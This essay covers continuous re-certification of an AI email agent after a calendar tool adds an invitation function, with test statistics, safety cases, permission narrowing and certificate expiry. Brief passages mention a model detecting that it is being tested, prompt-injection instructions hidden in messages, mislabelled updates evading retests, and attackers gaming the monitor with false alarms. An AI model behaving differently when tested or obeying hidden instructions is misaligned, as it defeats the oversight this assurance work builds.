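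The formula assumes that changes arrive at random. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that this assumption fit real web pages well in data from 270 websites over more than four months. But the calendar company ships an update every Monday, so the timing of a weekly check matters a great deal. The result of a Monday evening check stays current for nearly a week, while the result of a Sunday evening check is out of date the next day.

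The formula also leaves out the time a check takes. If a check takes two days and changes arrive once a week on average, there is a 25% chance that the version will change before the result is ready. If the check takes four weeks, the chance is 98%.

Finally, the formula counts every change, even a moved button, so with annual checks the certificate may be true for more than 2% of the time. If one change in a hundred made the certificate false, and each check led to an immediate repair, the certificate would be true about 78% of the time with annual checks and 94% with quarterly ones. Nobody knows what proportion of changes to agents' tools actually make a certificate false.

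Cho and Garcia-Molina warn that spending most of a limited certification budget on the tools that change most often can backfire. Suppose a directory can afford two checks a week for two tools, one of which changes nine times a week and the other once. If it checks each tool once a week, users run verified versions 37% of the time on average. If it divides the checks in proportion to the changes, the figure falls to 20%, because the first tool changes again within hours of each check and the second is checked only once every five weeks. A directory should also consider which tool could do more harm, and a dangerous tool that changes too often to check needs a different rule.

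### Holding updates until somebody has checked them

That rule could be to block each update until it passes its check. Users would keep the old version until then, so they would always run a verified version, however quickly changes arrive. But updates would reach them late. If a check takes two weeks, and the checker starts on the newest version each time it finishes a check, users will always be running a version between two and four weeks old.

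Blocking delays urgent fixes, which developers complained about under OpenAI's earlier lock on published tools. Common Criteria has the same patch dilemma on a longer timescale.

Suppose a check takes two days and the calendar company ships six security fixes a year. If each fix must be checked before release, users are left with a known flaw for 12 days a year, whereas if fixes can be checked after release, users run unchecked code for 12 days a year. Which is worse depends on whether outside attackers or the calendar company itself is the greater danger. For most established companies it is probably the attackers, so the scheme should allow urgent fixes to be released immediately and check them within a fixed time.

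To prevent abuse, this fast route should be open only to updates that add no functions or permissions. The invitation function could then not be released as an urgent fix. But a company could still hide harmful code in an update that looks like a repair, and users would be exposed until the check caught it, which it might not.

### Sorting changes by what they could do

Most of the calendar company's 52 updates a year don't deserve thousands of test runs. The scheme should sort them by what they could let the agent do, since one added line can matter more than a complete redesign. For the email agent, reasonable rules would be:

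1. If an update adds a function or permission, or if the tool moves to a new host or owner, hold the change and retest the agent.
2. If an update rewords a definition, run a short test, because the wording can change how the agent uses the tool.
3. If nothing visible has changed, repeat a small set of standard requests and compare the answers.

OpenAI already collects some of the information that re-verification needs. Its developer rules say that side effects should never be hidden, and that the definition of a tool that sends messages must make this clear. An error message quoted in the forum post *MCP submission blocked* shows that developers must also label whether each tool is read-only, whether it reaches outside systems, and whether it is destructive. An honest calendar company would label the invitation function as not read-only and as reaching outside systems.

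Authors assign these labels themselves, so an author who wants to avoid a retest can mislabel a change as minor. OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* says the submission form now requires an explanation for each label. That should reduce careless mistakes, but a dishonest author can still give a false explanation.

A better defence is to compare the label with something the author doesn't control. Sending an invitation requires write access to the calendar, so a "read-only" tool that asks the calendar provider for write access should trigger a retest automatically. The certifier can also have an independent reviewer examine a random 20% of updates labelled minor. An author who mislabels five major changes would have a 67% chance of having at least one reviewed. But the access check fails if the calendar company already had write access in January, and an author who mislabels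 only one major change has an 80% chance of avoiding review.

### Finding the evidence that no longer applies

The agent did pass its tests in January, but by March the customer can no longer learn much about the agent in use from some of those results.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) bases a scheme on the distinction between valid and applicable evidence. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and still in date, and applicable if the conditions under which it was collected still hold. For example, a test of an agent with a read-only calendar can be valid for a year but stop being applicable on the day the calendar can send invitations. The system maps which permissions depend on which claims, which claims depend on which evidence, and which conditions each piece of evidence depends on. When something changes, the system uses this map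 to re-examine only what the change could affect.

A safety case is one way to write down such a map. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. For the email agent, one claim might be that nothing leaves the customer's account without approval. The reasoning is that the agent can send things only by email and that the email function always asks for approval first. The evidence is 3,000 tests in which it asked.

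In March, the agent still asks before it sends an email, so the evidence is still valid. But the reasoning fails because email is no longer the only way to send something. Someone who had only the test reports could easily miss this, since every report would still be correct.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to keep such cases up to date as "living" safety cases. One program would build the case and add new test and monitoring results as they arrive. A government body or an accredited third party would use a second program to check that the case is complete and the evidence authentic. A registry would store each approved version so auditors could trace changes.

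*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) proposes that each change to ordinary software that AI agents help to write should automatically show which proofs and tests are now stale and which are still usable. The paper is a research agenda from the telecoms company Ericsson, not a working system.

All these proposals work only if someone has written down the right assumptions. If nobody had written in the January case that email was the only way to send things, no program would connect the new calendar function with the approval claim. Shajari concedes that finding missing dependencies is an unsolved problem. A partial remedy is to treat any new function that reaches outside systems as affecting every claim about sending or disclosing information, even if the map shows no connection.

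### What the evidence costs

Suppose the certifier wants to show that the agent rarely invites the wrong person. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 trials, this chance is below 5% if p exceeds about 0.1%, so after 3,000 trials without a failure, the certifier can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate that sends 200 invitations a day would still invite the wrong person about once every five days. If one trial fails, the certifier needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

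The trials must also be independent and resemble real work. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 results but covers only 30 scenarios, and the agent may fail every time in one that nobody included. If the model detects that it is being tested, a clean result may also not carry over to real work.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15. At that price, 3,000 trials would cost $15,000 to $45,000, and repeating them for each weekly update would cost $780,000 to $2.3 million a year, all to check one claim about one agent. But the paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, and at that rate 3,000 trials a week would cost less than $5,000 a year. Certifiers should therefore work out what their own tests cost before ruling out frequent retesting as unaffordable.

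Checking whether an agent has got worse often takes less testing than proving that it almost never fails. Bhardwaj calculates that a tester needs about 100 trials per scenario to detect a fall of ten percentage points in the success rate, assuming a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real decline. Larger declines take fewer trials to detect. In Bhardwaj's example, a support agent's accuracy drops from 93% to 71% after the supplier silently updates the model. About 20 trials would usually reveal that drop, whereas a drop from 93% to 92% would take almost 5,900.

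False alarms add up, though. With 50 scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an agent that hasn't changed would fail two or three on average. A certifier that tests every week would have to use a stricter threshold, which takes more trials, or rerun the failed scenarios before acting.

Bhardwaj also tried stopping each test as soon as the result was clear, which cut the number of trials by 78%. This works well for finding a decline, but it can't reduce the 3,000 clean trials needed for the 0.1% claim. Another method compares the pattern of steps an agent takes instead of whether it succeeded. It detected 86% of behavioural changes in a comparison where pass-or-fail results detected none. It is therefore good for deciding when to retest, but a changed pattern can be an improvement.

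### When old results can stand

The certifier can reuse a January result if the change doesn't affect anything the result depends on. For the email agent, the March retest might look like this:

| Claim | Trials in January | Does the January evidence still apply? | New trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads free times correctly | 3,000 | Probably, but it now has more tools to choose from | 300 |
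| It asks before it sends an email | 3,000 | Probably, with the same reservation | 300 |
| It ignores hidden instructions in messages | 3,000 | No, because an attack could now send invitations | 3,000 |
| It invites only people the customer named | None | There is none | 3,000 |
| The email company's staff can't read customers' mail | None (an audit) | Yes | None |

The short tests of 300 trials are worth running because adding a tool can disturb an agent's existing work, as the simulated tool changes in MCPEvol-Bench did. If all 300 trials succeed, the failure rate is probably below 1%. That is weaker evidence than January's, but it may be enough when combined with the old results.

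The retest takes 6,600 trials, compared with 12,000 for testing every claim in full. That saves less than half because the invitation function is a big change. The savings over a year are much larger if most updates are smaller. Suppose 2 of the calendar company's 52 updates are as big as this one, 10 reword a description and need 300 trials each, and the other 40 need only the small set of standard requests. Not counting those requests, the email company would need 16,200 trials a year, compared with 624,000 if it repeated everything after each update. At $5 a trial, that is $81,000 instead of $3.1 million.

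Popular tools also require more retesting. If 1,000 certified agents use the calendar tool, its new function triggers 1,000 retests. The agents' owners could share one test of the tool itself, such as whether it sends an invitation only to the addresses it receives. But each owner has to test separately whether their agent picks the right addresses, because that depends on the agent's own model and instructions.

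Stored records of earlier runs can also save money. If the certifier adds a rule in June that the agent must never mention medical appointments, it can search the old records for violations without running the agent again. But records from before March can't show how the agent uses a function added that month.

### Keeping the tests from becoming familiar

If the certifier uses the same tests every week, the email company will learn them, even without cheating. Its programmers see which requests cause failures and fix those cases, so the score improves more than the agent does.

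The usual answer is to draw new tests each time from a large private collection. But an agent's owner can normally see the requests its agent receives, so each test stops being secret once it is used. If the certifier draws 300 tests a week at random from a collection of 10,000, the owner will have seen about 80% of them within a year. The certifier therefore has to keep writing new tests.

AI could write the tests with little effort, but Britto warns that the code, the specification and the tests may all come from the same family of models and repeat the same mistake. If a model wrongly assumes that everyone copied on an email should get an invitation, it may write an agent that invites them all and a test that the agent passes. Tests written by a different model, or by people who haven't seen the code, should catch more of these errors.

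Changing the tests also makes results harder to compare. If the agent scores 95% in March and 92% in April, the April tests may have been harder. Running the January version of the agent on the April tests would settle this, but that is possible only if the supplier still offers the old model and somebody kept a copy of everything else, including the old calendar tool.

### Narrowing permissions during a retest

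Customers can keep using the email agent while the certifier runs 6,600 trials. The agent's software can keep the old definition of the calendar tool, as OpenAI's directory does when its daily scan holds a change. Or it can limit invitations to, say, five a day, sent only to colleagues. If the retest takes three days, the agent could then send at most 15 wrong invitations per customer.

Shajari's scheme would make such adjustments automatically. The customer sets the maximum permissions for the agent. The system works out which claims the applicable evidence supports, and the customer's policy determines which of those permissions the agent has at the moment. New evidence can restore permissions but never raise the maximum, and the agent may not take any consequential action that the customer hasn't explicitly allowed.

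An agent may lose permission for an action after the action is approved but before it is carried out. Suppose the agent gets approval to send an invitation at 9:00 and queues it. At 9:05 the system withdraws permission to send invitations, and at 9:10 a program works through the queue. An ordinary program might send the invitation because it was approved. In Shajari's scheme, a number goes up whenever the agent's permissions change, and each approval carries the number that was current when it was granted. By 9:10 the number on the 9:00 approval is out of date, so the program rejects it and the agent has to ask again.

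Shajari tested this with a share-trading agent and a simulated broker. In normal market conditions, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under a ceiling of $30,000. Shajari then switched to market conditions that the agent's evidence didn't cover, without changing the agent. The system cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose practice orders for a person to approve. When normal conditions returned, the agent regained its earlier permissions. With the same evidence but a more permissive policy, the agent kept live trading with a limit of $5,000. Changing the display's colour theme didn't affect the agent's permissions.

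In another test, the system approved an action and then reduced the agent's permissions before the action went through. The program in front of the broker rejected the action, and the broker never received it.

These tests show that the software does what its designer intended in one setting. Shajari wrote both the software and the tests, and nobody has compared the scheme with a well-built alternative. In the tests, the system also received direct notice that the market had changed. In real use, something would have to detect the change first, and the agent would keep its old permissions until then. The scheme also cannot recall an action once an outside company has accepted it. If the permission changes just after the email provider accepts the invitation, the invitation still goes out.

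A system that cuts permissions automatically gives attackers a new target. They could try to disable the email agent by triggering false alarms until it lost most of its permissions. Shajari suggests requiring a second source before acting on ambiguous evidence, but reacting at once to clear signs of tampering. That seems sensible but is untested, and waiting for a second source gives a real attacker more time.

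### Letting a certificate lapse

The certifier can give each kind of evidence its own expiry date. For the email agent, a comparison of tool definitions might stay valid for three days, a behaviour test for three months and a check of the tool's ownership for a year. If the comparison runs daily, the certificate remains valid through two missed runs. If more runs are missed, it expires automatically, like a web certificate that nobody renews, even if the certifier has gone out of business.

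The drawback of automatic expiry is that if the comparison program breaks down for four days, every agent that depends on it loses its certificate at once. It would be better for these agents to fall back to reading and drafting than to stop working altogether. Revocation is for cases that can't wait for a certificate to expire, such as when there is proof that the calendar company has been selling appointments.

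If the agent fails the March retest, the certifier can still issue a certificate that excludes invitations. Common Criteria vendors have narrowed certificates in a similar way, but customers still had the flawed part installed. The certifier should therefore require the agent's software to block invitations, so that the deployed agent matches the narrower certificate.

Somebody also has to act on the results. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that non-engineers built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When asked, nobody could say how they would find out if it stopped working or who would get the warning.

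Their framework, from July 2026, starts with a list of everything an agent depends on. A "readiness contract" then sets minimum conditions, for example that the calendar tool responds with the expected fields and that the agent has a named owner. Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, diagnoses any failure and sends it to the person responsible. If the software can't check something, such as a private setting, it must report "unknown" instead of a pass. This rule is especially useful for hosted tools, where much of what matters is hidden.

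Levy and Berger tested a prototype on six scenarios they wrote themselves, and it gave the expected answer in all six. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real failures, this result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

The prototype is itself an AI system, so a change to its model can make it a worse checker. A certifier could test for this by planting harmless copies of known bad changes, such as a calendar tool with an undeclared invitation function, and counting how many the checker reports. If the checker reported 20 out of 20, its miss rate for changes of that kind would probably be below 14%. Levy and Berger leave checking the checker to future work.
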